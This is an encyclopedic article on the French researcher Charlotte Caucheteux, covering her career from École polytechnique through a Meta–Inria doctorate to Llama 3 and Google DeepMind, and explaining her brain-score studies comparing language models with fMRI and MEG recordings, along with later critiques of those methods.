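# Charlotte Caucheteux: career and research on brains and language models

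## Education, doctorate and later posts

Charlotte Caucheteux is a French machine-learning researcher who compares language models with the human brain. She did most of this work between 2020 and 2023 as a doctoral student in the Paris area, shared between Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the company laboratory now known as Meta AI, and Inria, the French national institute for computer science. In her second year, she stated her research question in a speaker biography on Underline, a site for conference talks: "Do these models process language similar to the human brain?" To answer it, she compared the numbers inside a model, rather than the text it writes, with recordings of people's brain activity. She hoped to learn how the brain handles language and to find ideas for better algorithms.

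### Language models and brain recordings

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them. Some predict the next word, and others fill in hidden words. Most are transformers, networks built in layers, in which each word's representation draws on other words in the text. A sentence enters a transformer as one list of numbers per word, and each layer recalculates the lists and passes them to the next. The numbers are the model's activations, and the list for one word at one layer is that word's embedding. "Bank" starts with the same list in "river bank" and "bank loan", but a few layers later the lists differ because the network has added information from the neighbouring words.

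Caucheteux used two techniques to measure brain activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises where neurons have been active. It divides the brain into voxels, volumes a few millimetres across, so it locates activity precisely. But the blood takes about five seconds to respond fully, and by then a speaker has said about a dozen more words. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of brain activity from outside the head every millisecond, but it locates their sources only roughly. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) used fMRI to locate brain activity and MEG to time it.

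A researcher can give the same sentence to a person and a neural network, record a set of numbers from each, and measure how well one set predicts the other.

### From École polytechnique to Facebook AI Research

Caucheteux lists a BSc and MSc from École polytechnique, the engineering school south of Paris, on her web page, with a specialisation in machine learning. Most of the dates and several of the stages below come from Stackforce's *Charlotte Caucheteux*, a March 2026 third-party copy of her professional profile. According to that copy, she spent two years in a preparatory class for business schools, then a year at HEC Paris, a business school, while taking a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics at Paris 1. She was at École polytechnique from 2015 to 2019.

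Her first projects were mostly medical. Her Stackforce profile lists a student project in epidemiology with Inserm, the French medical research institute, on how environmental exposures relate to obesity in 1,200 children. In the summer of 2017 she was an intern at Owkin, a start-up that applies AI to cancer research and drug discovery. There she analysed about 250,000 trials in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov and built a model to predict which would succeed. The profile gives the model's accuracy as 90%, which is hard to judge without knowing what share of the trials succeeded. In 2018 she spent a few months at BCG Gamma, the data-science arm of the Boston Consulting Group.

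She turned to language that autumn as a research assistant at the École normale supérieure, under Emmanuel Dupoux. She worked on speech-recognition networks meant to simulate how lip reading helps children learn the sounds of their language. From June to September 2019 she was an intern at FAIR, supervised by Jean-Rémi King and Marco Baroni, and worked on two subjects. The first was close to that of her later doctorate. She tested how well brain signals, recorded with MEG while people read a text, predicted different embeddings of the words and sentences. Some embeddings came from word2vec and fastText, which give a word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, and others came from ELMo, which computes a new list for each sentence. The second subject was compositional processing, the splitting of a task or an idea into parts. The plan was to design one task for both people and algorithms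 and see where they differed.

Around the same time, she and two teammates founded NoArtist, a collective that makes and exhibits AI-generated art. Caucheteux dates it to 2019, and Stackforce to December 2018. The group worked with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. One exhibition drew about a thousand visitors, and the members gave public talks on AI. The profile copy has the headline "Co-Founder" and lists nothing she founded other than NoArtist.

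Caucheteux returned to medicine during the COVID pandemic. According to the profile, she was a volunteer data scientist at Assistance Publique–Hôpitaux de Paris (AP-HP), the Paris public hospital group, from March to August 2020. Her own page dates the job to 2019, which must be a mistake, since she describes it as work during the pandemic. She worked on Covidom, an app through which patients with mild or moderate COVID answered daily questions from home while a regional centre dealt with the alerts. Her tasks included ranking the alerts and analysing the patient database to decide whom to target for testing. Ranking mattered because there were so many alerts. According to *Effectiveness and Medicoeconomic Evaluation of Home Monitoring of Patients With Mild COVID-19*, the centre handled 285,496 alerts from 60,073 patients and sent out emergency services 518 times, about once for every 550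 alerts.

She was also one of the many co-authors of *International electronic health record-derived COVID-19 clinical course profiles* (Brat, Weber and colleagues, August 2020). The study pooled laboratory results for 27,584 COVID cases from 96 hospitals in five countries, including 39 AP-HP hospitals. Alexandre Gramfort of Inria, by then her doctoral supervisor, was another co-author.

### A doctorate between Meta and Inria

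Caucheteux began her doctorate in May 2020, according to Stackforce. King supervised her at Meta and Gramfort at Inria, and Université Paris-Saclay awarded the degree. Companies in France often share doctoral students with public laboratories. Under the usual contract, called CIFRE, the company employs the student for three years and the state pays part of the cost. The company and a public laboratory supervise the research together, and a university awards the degree. Meta AI's *Stéphane d'Ascoli* uses the term "resident Ph.D. student" for a student based at Meta's Paris laboratory.

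King, a neuroscientist, was already comparing networks with brains before Caucheteux made this the subject of her thesis. In the abstract of a 2021 talk, he described tests of networks trained on images or sounds, on single words, and on whole sentences. He tested whether a weighted sum of each network's activations matched people's brain responses to written words, recorded from 204 people with MEG, 589 with fMRI, and 176 patients with electrodes inside the skull. Each family of networks matched brain activity in different areas and at different times during reading. Only some of the networks became more brain-like with training.

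Gramfort brought expertise in statistics and signal processing. He is one of the main developers of MNE-Python, a widely used open-source package for analysing MEG and EEG (electroencephalography, which records electrical activity at the scalp), and he supervised other theses on the mathematics of such signals. His expertise mattered a great deal because Caucheteux's thesis consists almost entirely of correlations. Raw brain recordings are mostly noise, and an fMRI image has tens of thousands of voxels, so a careless analysis will find spurious correlations.

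Gramfort's team at Inria was called Parietal when she arrived. On 1 April 2022, about two years into her doctorate, a new team called MIND (Models and Inference for Neuroimaging Data) partly replaced it. Inria runs MIND together with the CEA, the French atomic and alternative energies commission, according to CEA's *kick-off meeting for the MIND team* (2023). Its members work at the Inria centre in Saclay and at NeuroSpin, the CEA's brain-imaging centre nearby. CEA's *NeuroSpin* (2020) lists MIND among the centre's research units, and MRI scanners, EEG and MEG among its equipment. In most of its work, the team uses AI as a tool, to get sharper images faster or to search large databases of scans. It also uses AI as a model of the brain, and the CEA's example is language processing, Caucheteux's subject.

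### The thesis and the papers

Her thesis, *Language representations in deep learning algorithms and the brain*, dates from 2023. According to Stackforce, she graduated that May, finished her studies in August and left her student post at Meta in October. She probably defended her thesis in the spring and stayed on for a few months.

The scale of the data was unusual for the field. In her abstract, reproduced in Grafiati's *Thèses sur le sujet « Traitement du language »*, Caucheteux describes recordings from more than 500 people and activations from thousands of networks. The participants heard or read isolated words, sentences or whole stories, in Dutch, English or French. This variety makes it less likely that a resemblance between model and brain comes from just one set of recordings or one kind of text.

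She first argues that language models resemble the brain in a structured way. Their activations predict brain responses best in the regions that neuroscientists already associate with language, for the networks that perform best, and in the participants who understood the stories best. Early layers match auditory areas and the temporal lobe, while deep layers match frontal and parietal areas, which handle more abstract processing. She then uses the networks to separate how the brain handles syntax from how it handles meaning. Finally, she argues that the brain appears to predict further ahead than language models do, and at several levels of abstraction, while most models learn to predict only nearby words. Overall, she judges that modern algorithms are "still far from processing language in the same way that humans ...".

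The thesis grew out of a series of papers, most of them written with both supervisors. The list below draws on *Charlotte Caucheteux*, her page in the computer-science bibliography dblp, and on the profile copy. It also includes the journal articles that dblp leaves out.

- 2021: *Disentangling syntax and semantics in the brain with deep networks*, with Gramfort and King, at the machine-learning conference ICML.
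- 2021: a second paper, *Model-based analysis of brain activity reveals the hierarchy of language in 305 subjects*, with Gramfort and King, in the Findings of the language-technology conference EMNLP.
- February 2022: *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, by Caucheteux and King alone, in *Communications Biology*, on what makes some models more brain-like than others.
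- 2022: a study of story comprehension with Gramfort and King, in *Scientific Reports*, which began as the preprint *GPT-2's activations predict the degree of semantic comprehension in the human brain*.
- 2022: *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain with self-supervised learning*, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Juliette Millet and Caucheteux share first authorship, with Pierre Orhan, Yves Boubenec, Gramfort, Ewan Dunbar, Christophe Pallier and King. Self-supervised learning means training on raw data, here sound, without human labels.
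- March 2023: *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain listening to speech*, with Gramfort and King, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, on how far ahead the brain predicts. A first version appeared as a preprint in November 2021.
- October 2023: *Decoding speech perception from non-invasive brain recordings*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, on working out what people are hearing from their brain signals. Alexandre Défossez is first author, with Caucheteux, Jérémy Rapin, Ori Kabeli and King.

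### Llama and Google DeepMind

After her doctorate, Caucheteux joined Meta's generative AI team in October 2023, according to Stackforce, to work on Llama, the company's family of openly released language models.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's own account of the project, lists Caucheteux among its "core contributors", who worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project's runtime. The paper appeared on 31 July 2024 with 559 authors, and ordinary contributors needed to have worked on the project for only a fifth of its runtime. Both lists are alphabetical by first name, so her position among the core contributors doesn't indicate her share of the work. In the paper, Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues (2024) presented models with up to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and judged them comparable to GPT-4, then among the leading models.

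According to the profile copy, her work on the team included "zero-shot tools" for Llama 3, which in this field means getting a model to use software tools not included in its training. She also worked on mixture-of-experts models, in which each word passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The profile gives her last role at Meta as technical lead of Memory, a project to help language models handle very large amounts of context and new sources of information.

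According to Stackforce, she left Meta in July 2025 to join Google DeepMind as a research scientist, building language models and multimodal models (which take in images or other data besides text) for healthcare. The move fits her earlier interest in medicine, from Owkin to Covidom.

Caucheteux was still being credited on brain research in 2026. Joséphine Raugel, a doctoral student at Meta and the École normale supérieure, lists a FAIR paper from that year whose many co-authors include Caucheteux, King, Défossez, Millet and Orhan. The paper describes Neuralset, a software package and benchmark that gives researchers common datasets, metrics and baselines for comparing how well different networks predict brain activity.

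## Measuring how closely language models match the brain

Caucheteux compares networks with people using a measurement called the brain score. It is the correlation between brain responses recorded by a scanner and those predicted from a network's activations.

### From sentences to a score

The person and the network first receive the same sentences. In Caucheteux and King's 2022 study, participants read Dutch sentences one word at a time, and the network received only the words the reader had already seen. For "on" in "the cat is on the mat", the researchers took the activations that the network computed from "the cat is on".

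This produces two tables of numbers. X has a row for each word and a column for each activation. Y has a row for each word and a column for each voxel or MEG sensor. The next step is to find a third table, W, whose weights turn X into a good estimate of Y. Caucheteux and King used ridge regression, which gives the weights directly:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and λ is a positive number. If λ were zero, the formula would become ordinary least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the data used to fit them. Because a network supplies hundreds of columns and the recordings are mostly noise, those weights would fit the noise. A larger λ limits this by pulling the weights towards zero. Caucheteux and King tried 20 values of λ and chose among them using only the training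 data.

They then used the weights to predict responses to sentences left out of the fitting, and correlated the predictions with the recordings. Suppose that the predictions for one voxel over four words are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the recordings are 2, 1, 4 and 3. Both lists average 2.5. The predictions differ from that average by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the recordings by −0.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Multiplying each prediction's difference by the matching recording's and adding up the products gives 3. The squared differences add up to 5 in each list, so the correlation is 3 divided by √(5 × 5), or 0.6. Both lists rise overall, but the recordings fall from the first word to the second and from the third to the fourth, where the predictions rise.

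fMRI needs an extra step because the blood responds so slowly. Caucheteux and King gave the regression five delayed copies of the activations, at delays of 2 to 10 seconds, and let it weight each copy separately. In effect, it learns the shape of the blood response from the data. MEG has no such lag, so they ran a separate regression for each moment after a word appeared. This is how they could tell when a given kind of information shows up in the brain.

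No model can reach a correlation of 1 with a noisy recording. To estimate the highest achievable correlation, called the noise ceiling, they ran the same regression with other people's brain responses in place of the network. They predicted each person's response to a sentence from the average response of everyone else who had read it.

### The 2022 study

Caucheteux and King first posted this work as a preprint in 2020. They selected 102 right-handed Dutch speakers from an existing open dataset. These people had read sentences of 9 to 15 words in two one-hour sessions, one with fMRI and one with MEG. Each read 120 of the 400 different sentences. After technical exclusions, the main results cover 100 people for fMRI and 95 for MEG.

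Earlier studies had mostly compared ready-made models, which differ in size, design, training task and training text all at once, so Caucheteux and King trained their own. They combined three depths (4, 8 or 12 layers), three widths (128, 256 or 512 activations per word), two numbers of attention heads (the parts of a layer that fetch information from other words) and two training tasks (predicting the next word or filling in hidden words), which makes 36 architectures. All of them learned from the same 278 million words of Dutch Wikipedia. Caucheteux and King saved each model at about 100 stages of training, from untrained to fully trained. This gave 32,400 embeddings, one for each layer of each saved model, and each embedding had its own brain score.

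To separate levels of processing, they compared three kinds of representation. The visual representation came from an image network that recognises written words. The lexical one came from a transformer's input layer, which gives a word the same numbers whatever its context. The compositional one came from a middle layer, where the transformer has combined the word with the words before it.

| Average correlation | fMRI | MEG |
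|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Compositional embedding | 0.048 | 0.041 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.060 | 0.020 |

These correlations are very small. A correlation of 0.048 accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in a recording. Each is computed on single responses in single voxels or sensors, without averaging over repetitions, and the average includes parts of the brain that barely respond to language. The scores are still far above chance, and the fMRI score is 80% of its ceiling.

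The MEG score is twice its ceiling, so the ceiling can't be a true maximum. It is the score of another, fairly weak predictor, which relies on other people's recordings. Those recordings contain noise, and people's heads are positioned differently in the scanner, while a network's activations contain no measurement noise. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, had a similar problem with a ceiling based on replaying one story to the same person. In some voxels, random noise pushed the measured correlation above the estimated maximum. The MEG result therefore doesn't mean that the network captured everything predictable.

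The timing fits what neuroscientists already believed about reading. The visual representation predicted activity best in the primary visual cortex, about 100 milliseconds after a word appeared. The lexical representation began to improve the predictions at around 200 milliseconds in the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, and its contribution peaked at around 400 milliseconds in the left temporal and frontal lobes. The gain from the compositional representation peaked after about a second, across many regions in both hemispheres, when the next word was already on the screen. Caucheteux and King suggest that the complexity of the sentences may have slowed readers down.

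Middle layers also scored higher than the input and output layers in every architecture. In fMRI, the difference was 0.031 for the input layer and 0.011 for the output layer. One plausible reason is that the input layer has no context yet, while the output layer is already specialized for the particular word the network must produce.

### Why the convergence is only partial

A regression on enough network activations might predict brain responses by chance. Caucheteux and King therefore tested whether brain scores rise as networks get better at language, a pattern they call convergence. Across the embeddings, the correlation between brain score and accuracy at predicting words was 0.77 in MEG and 0.57 in fMRI. For middle layers alone, it was 0.86 in MEG and 0.81 in fMRI.

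A network's accuracy correlates with its depth, width and amount of training, so they also tried to isolate the contribution of accuracy. They trained a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, to predict brain scores from the properties of each network, and then shuffled one property at a time. Shuffling accuracy worsened the forest's predictions most, lowering their correlation with the true scores by 0.56 in fMRI and 0.51 in MEG.

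Much of the range in prediction accuracy comes from testing the same networks at different stages of training. The result is therefore strong evidence that learning to predict words makes a transformer more brain-like, but weaker evidence that the more accurate of two fully trained models will be more brain-like. In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022), Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues found that training improved the fit to brain data for every type of network they tried, but that prediction accuracy was a poor guide to which type fit best.

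Two results explain the word "partially" in the title. Untrained networks, whose weights are random, already scored about 40% as high as the compositional embedding, so some of the match doesn't depend on knowing a language. The most accurate networks also weren't the most brain-like. Among those that predicted the next word, the best match to fMRI was 32% accurate and the best match to MEG was 43% accurate, while the most accurate networks reached 46% and scored significantly lower. Caucheteux and King speculate that these networks had become too specialised in predicting the next word, which is only part of what the brain does, and that the brain may also predict further ahead.

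They also list differences between the brain and transformers that would remain however high the brain score. The brain is recurrent, meaning that its signals loop back, while a transformer passes information forward from layer to layer, though they add that a large enough feedforward network may carry out similar computations. People also learn from relatively few sentences, grounded in experience of the world, while transformers learn from huge databases of text.

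### Shuffled sentences and simple confounds

At about the same time, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method, comparing 43 existing models on three small datasets with ten, five and five participants. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, did best and accounted for all of the explainable variation in one dataset. Models that predicted words better had higher scores, and untrained transformers did surprisingly well. Caucheteux and King cite the agreement as support for their own result.

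The most serious criticism of brain scores began with a re-analysis of those three datasets. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) objected first to how Schrimpf's group had divided the data into training and test sets. In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences. Schrimpf's group had shuffled the sentences before dividing them, so a test sentence could have neighbours from its own passage in the training data. Brain signals change slowly, so responses to neighbouring sentences resemble each other whatever the words are. Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contains no language and gives similar numbers to sentences from the same passage and unrelated numbers to sentences from different passages. With shuffled data, this model predicted brain responses better than GPT-2 XL did.

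The same group followed this with *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), first released as a preprint in 2025. When they kept whole passages, sentences or stories together, the link between word prediction and brain score on these datasets disappeared, except for the gap between language models and simpler context-free word embeddings. They also tested a baseline of two trivial features, the position of a word or sentence and the number of words per recording, which accounted for over 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL could predict. With context-free word embeddings added where they helped, the baseline accounted for over 80% of what the trained model could predict.

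The objection about shuffling doesn't apply to Caucheteux, because she and King kept each block of five consecutive sentences together when dividing their data. In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase checked five of her papers and found that all used contiguous splits. He called the critique "unequivocally correct" about the studies it examined, but worried that readers would take it as a verdict on the whole field. He also pointed out that Caucheteux and King had found the link with word prediction in about 100 people. In the 2026 version of the critique, Hadidi and colleagues report that only one of the 28 studies they reviewed on other datasets had shuffled its data, and they describe the wider evidence on word prediction as mixed but leaning positive.

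The objection about simple features is harder to dismiss. Caucheteux and King note that their embeddings carry the position of a word in its sentence, and they use this to explain why language embeddings predict activity in the visual cortex. But their main comparisons are with visual and lexical embeddings, and they don't test position on its own. Position could well account for some of their untrained networks' score. It is less likely to explain the rise during training, since an untrained transformer already has that information.

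The dispute strengthened one of Caucheteux's findings with King, that the middle layers of language models match the brain best. On the main dataset, the middle layers of GPT-2 XL scored best when whole passages were held out, whereas the early and late layers scored best when the data were shuffled.

### From a high score to a shared computation

Even a score free of confounds does not explain why the network and the brain match. Schrimpf's group took their results as evidence that prediction "fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain". Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, likewise argued that people and models both work by continually predicting the next word. Besides brain scores, their evidence included signs of upcoming words in brain activity hundreds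 of milliseconds before the words were spoken.

Antonello and Huth offer another explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024). To predict the next word well, a network has to learn a lot about language, including parts of speech, topics and which noun a pronoun refers to. Any system that understands language needs much of the same information, whether or not it makes predictions. On this account, the network and the brain share features because both deal with language, and next-word prediction is just a good way to discover those features. A brain score can't be used to decide between the two explanations, because both predict that better language models will score higher.

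Some later evidence favours the second. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 fMRI studies, describes work by Merlin and Toneva, who controlled for information about individual words and for accuracy at predicting the next word. Part of the match in language regions remained, so prediction alone can't explain the match.

The regression is a further difficulty because it reweights a network's activations before comparing them with brain recordings. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how much this matters using simulated data, so that they knew which model was correct. They used 20 vision models to simulate people's judgements of which object in a set is the odd one out, then fitted all 20 to each set of simulated judgements. The model that had produced the data fitted best less than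 80% of the time, even with millions of simulated trials. The test involved images and behaviour rather than sentences and brain recordings, but it used the same kind of fitting, and brain recordings are hardly less noisy. A small difference in score between two good models is therefore probably weak evidence of which is closer to the brain.

Caucheteux and King count something as represented if a weighted sum can read it out, which is roughly what a single neuron could do with its inputs. A high score therefore means that some of the same information is accessible in both systems, though they could compute it in different ways. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* suggests that the network also lacks some of the brain's information. The brain responses that models predicted badly mostly involved social and emotional understanding and physical common sense. Further training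 of GPT-2 XL on those subjects improved the match.

### Larger models

The networks in the 2022 study were very small by later standards, so the pattern may not hold at larger scales. Antonello and colleagues tested models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, using public brain recordings of three people listening to 20 hours of podcast stories. Scores rose by about 4.4% for each tenfold increase in size, then levelled off above 30 billion parameters.

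They suspected that the regression was at fault. They had about 33,000 data points per voxel and used four delayed copies of the activations. The 30-billion-parameter model has 7,168 activations per layer, which makes 28,672 columns. The next larger model has 9,216, which makes 36,864 columns, more than the number of data points. A model that large could contain better information about language and still get a lower score.

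In *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024) found that brain scores rose even more consistently with model size. They tested 28 models with up to 14.2 billion parameters on the averaged fMRI responses of 49 people listening to *The Little Prince*, and the correlation between score and the logarithm of size was 0.95. Among the ten models above 3 billion parameters, size no longer predicted the score significantly, but accuracy at predicting words still did, with no sign of the decline that Caucheteux and King had seen.

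But larger models also give the regression more columns to work with, which can raise a score by itself. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues removed this advantage by taking 128 activations from every model. Schrimpf is one of the senior authors, and the team adopted stricter splits in response to Feghhi and colleagues. They followed eight models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, through training on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The match to the brain rose along with word prediction up to about 2 billion tokens, after which the relationship weakened. The match peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens and then stayed level or fell, at every model size. Among the fully trained models, average scores fell from 1 billion parameters upwards.

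This looks much like the curve that Caucheteux and King described, in which resemblance to the brain rises early in training and then diverges from prediction performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that untrained models scored about half as high as trained ones under the stricter splits. They attribute this to the way a transformer combines words and marks their positions, which is compatible with the critics' explanation.

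Two studies from 2026 also found little benefit from size beyond a few billion parameters. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, models with 3 billion parameters predicted fMRI responses about as well as larger ones. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* covers six models from three families and 112 listeners in English, Chinese and French. Increasing model size from about 7 billion to 14 billion parameters brought no consistent gain.

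## Separating syntax from meaning and testing long-range prediction

A brain score doesn't show whether the information a model shares with the brain concerns grammar, meaning or something else. GPT-2 mixes all of these in every embedding. Working with Gramfort and King, Caucheteux first tried to separate them. She then asked whether the embeddings lack a forecast, present in the brain, of words that are still seconds away.

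These studies all use Narratives, a public collection of fMRI recordings of 345 people listening to 27 spoken stories in English. The number of listeners varies between studies because each selected different stories and dropped noisy recordings. The model is the smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers and 768 activations per layer.

### Averaging out the meaning

In *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021) divided lexical and compositional information further into syntax and semantics. Syntax is the structure of a sentence regardless of its meaning, and semantics is the remaining information. A word's part of speech is lexical syntax, and the tree of grammatical links between words is compositional syntax. The meaning of "happy" is lexical semantics, and the meaning of "not very happy", roughly "sad", is compositional semantics.

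To isolate syntax, Caucheteux and her colleagues averaged GPT-2's activations over sentences that share a structure but have unrelated meanings. Averaging preserves what the structure contributes and should cancel out the meanings. For example, "a boy goes to a pool" and "this boat floats near the shore" have much the same structure as "the cat is on the mat". If one of GPT-2's activations were 0.9 at "mat", 0.3 at "pool" and 0.5 at "shore" (invented numbers), the average of the last two, 0.4, would estimate the syntactic part of the activation at "mat". Subtracting it from 0.9 would leave 0.5, the semantic part.

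In general, the activations Ψ for any sentence w′ with the right structure are

Ψ(w′) = ψ + z

where ψ is the syntactic part that all such sentences share and z depends on what w′ happens to mean. If z averages to zero across these sentences, the mean over more and more of them approaches ψ. Caucheteux and her co-authors used ten for each sentence of the stories. A parser labelled every word with its part of speech and grammatical role, and a program swapped in other words with the same labels. They corrected the grammar automatically and kept the sentences whose trees came closest to the original.

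They also checked that the averaging worked. A linear model could still decode a word's part of speech and the depth of the syntactic tree from the averaged activations. It could decode the word's frequency, semantic category and context-free embedding only from the full activations.

To compare GPT-2 with the brain, they averaged the listeners' responses to each story and used the model's ninth layer. They calculated the semantic share of the match by subtracting the brain score of the syntactic part from that of the full activations. They counted only gains over a baseline of simple speech features, such as the number of words and phonemes per scan. They also tested random sentences of the same length as the originals, and these scored lower than the syntactic activations. These precautions partly address the later criticism that trivial features can inflate brain scores.

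The full activations scored almost twice as high as context-free embeddings in temporal, lower frontal and lower parietal areas. Compositional syntax improved predictions across both temporal lobes and the lower frontal cortex. Compositional meaning improved them across a wide network, most strongly in the cingulate, supramarginal and middle frontal cortex. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether syntax has its own specialised area, and Caucheteux and colleagues take their maps as evidence that it doesn't.

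Two features of the method weaken that conclusion. Language areas lie in slightly different places in different people, so averaging many brains can make a compact area look spread out. The researchers also acknowledge that "semantics" here means whatever remains after syntax is removed, which includes emotional tone and writing style as well as meaning.

### Scrambled stories and comprehension

The same averaging can remove context instead of meaning. In 2011, Yulia Lerner and colleagues played a seven-minute story to seven people in an fMRI scanner, both intact and with its sounds, words, sentences or paragraphs scrambled. Auditory areas responded similarly across listeners even when the story was badly scrambled, but frontal and parietal areas did so only when whole sentences or paragraphs were intact. This suggested a hierarchy in which higher areas combine information over longer stretches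 of speech.

In *Model-based analysis of brain activity reveals the hierarchy of language*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021) recovered most of this hierarchy by scrambling GPT-2's input instead of the story people heard. To represent a sentence without its context, for example, they placed it after ten different random contexts and averaged the activations. They tested how well these activations predicted brain responses to intact stories, first in 75 people who had heard Lerner's story and then in 305 people who had heard fifteen stories.

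The results didn't fully match Lerner's, because frontal areas responded to single words as well as to sentences and paragraphs. Lerner's data aren't public, so Caucheteux and colleagues couldn't tell whether their method was more sensitive or the listeners differed. The method also assumes that a random context doesn't affect the brain's response to the current sentence, which is unlikely to be strictly true. Its advantage is that one recording of an ordinary story can replace separate scans for each condition.

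A third study, *Deep language algorithms predict semantic comprehension from brain activity* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2022), compared 101 listeners' brain scores with their answers to questionnaires given after seven stories. The two had a correlation of 0.50 across 237 listener-story pairs. The correlation was also above 0.40 within each story, so it didn't arise only because some stories are easier than others. Simple speech features gave a correlation of only 0.17. The link was strongest in areas such as the angular and supramarginal gyri, where GPT-2 didn't predict activity especially well overall.

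A correlation of 0.50 accounts for a quarter of the variability in comprehension, which leaves three quarters unexplained, not half as Caucheteux and colleagues write. The cause of the correlation is also uncertain. Someone whose mind wanders will understand less of a story, and their brain activity will probably follow it less closely, whether or not the brain uses anything like GPT-2's representations. Supplementary analyses suggested that attention explains part, but not all, of the correlation.

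### The forecast score

Predictive coding is the theory that the brain continually predicts its input, compares the prediction with what arrives and corrects its internal model. Caucheteux and her co-authors set out to test versions of the theory in which higher areas of the brain predict further ahead and more abstractly than lower ones. GPT-2 learned only to predict the next word, so *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) tests whether information about later words would make GPT-2 a better match for the brain.

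They analysed 304 listeners, who had each heard 26 minutes of stories on average. They first computed brain scores from GPT-2's eighth layer in the usual way. Then they added a "forecast window", the embeddings of seven consecutive words that come later in the story, and ran the regression again. The forecast score is the gain:

F(d) = R(X ⊕ X̃(d)) − R(X)

Here R is the brain score, X holds the activations for the current word, X̃(d) holds those for the window, and ⊕ means placing the two side by side. The distance d runs from the current word to the last word in the seven-word window, so the window starts at d − 6. For d = 8, it covers the words 2 to 8 places after the current word. If a story begins "Once upon a time there lived an old king" and the current word is "once", the window runs from "a" to "king".

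Caucheteux and her colleagues tried distances from 10 words back to 30 words ahead. The gain in brain scores was largest at 8 words ahead, or about 3.15 seconds of speech, where it averaged 23%. Seven other transformers showed a similar peak in the 2021 preprint of the study.

The best distance was also slightly longer in frontal areas than in temporal ones. The inferior frontal gyrus and the front of the superior temporal sulcus differed by 0.9 words, or about a third of a second, which is less than the 1.5 seconds each fMRI scan takes. To measure how abstract the forecasts were, the researchers repeated the analysis with each of GPT-2's layers, assuming that deeper layers hold more abstract and contextual information. Frontal and parietal areas matched deeper layers best. The angular gyrus peaked 2.5 layers deeper than Heschl's gyrus, the first cortical area to process sound.

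They then used their earlier method to separate syntax from meaning in the window, generating ten possible continuations at each word with the same syntax as the real one. The semantic forecast score peaked at 8 words, mainly in frontal and parietal areas, while the syntactic score peaked at 5, in superior temporal and left frontal areas. At longer distances, including the syntactic window made predictions of brain activity worse, because it added columns to the regression without adding useful information. The researchers conclude only that they could not detect long-range syntactic forecasts in these data.

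As a final test, they trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia with two objectives, the usual next-word prediction and a new longer-range prediction. For the second, a frozen copy of GPT-2 supplied its layer-8 embedding of the word eight places ahead, and the network had to produce an output closer to that embedding than to 2,000 embeddings of other words. With the two objectives weighted equally, brain scores in the inferior frontal, angular and supramarginal gyri were more than 2% higher than those of a network given only extra next-word training. Auditory areas showed no significant gain.

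### Who is doing the predicting

The main objection to the forecast score is that neighbouring words are correlated. For example, "Holmes" usually follows "Sherlock". A later word therefore carries information about earlier ones, so a regression can use it to predict the brain's response to words the person has already heard, even if the brain predicted nothing.

In *Long-range and hierarchical language predictions in brains and algorithms*, the preprint of the study, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021) reported that filling the window with random words gave no gain. This control rules out the possibility that adding columns of any kind would raise the score. It doesn't address the objection, because random words have no connection with the story.

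Their other control comes closer to answering the objection. They replaced the true future words with continuations that GPT-2 generated from the story so far. The gain shrank but didn't disappear, so some of it doesn't depend on the words that actually came next. However, as Caucheteux and colleagues point out, a generated continuation is another transformation of the words already heard, and it may help simply because it describes them in a form the regression can use more easily. They attribute the remaining advantage of the true words to GPT-2's imperfect forecasts. The objection explains it equally well, since the true future words also carry information that the regression can exploit.

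Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, showed how strong this effect can be. They examined a related test, in which a word's embedding predicts brain activity before the word begins. Ariel Goldstein's group had used this test as evidence of prediction. Schönmann and colleagues replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech, which can't predict anything. An upcoming word's embedding still predicted the earlier sound above chance, and did so better when the word was easy to guess, a pattern Goldstein's group had also taken as a sign of prediction. Removing from each embedding whatever the previous word's embedding could explain didn't solve the problem, because the dependencies remained in the sound.

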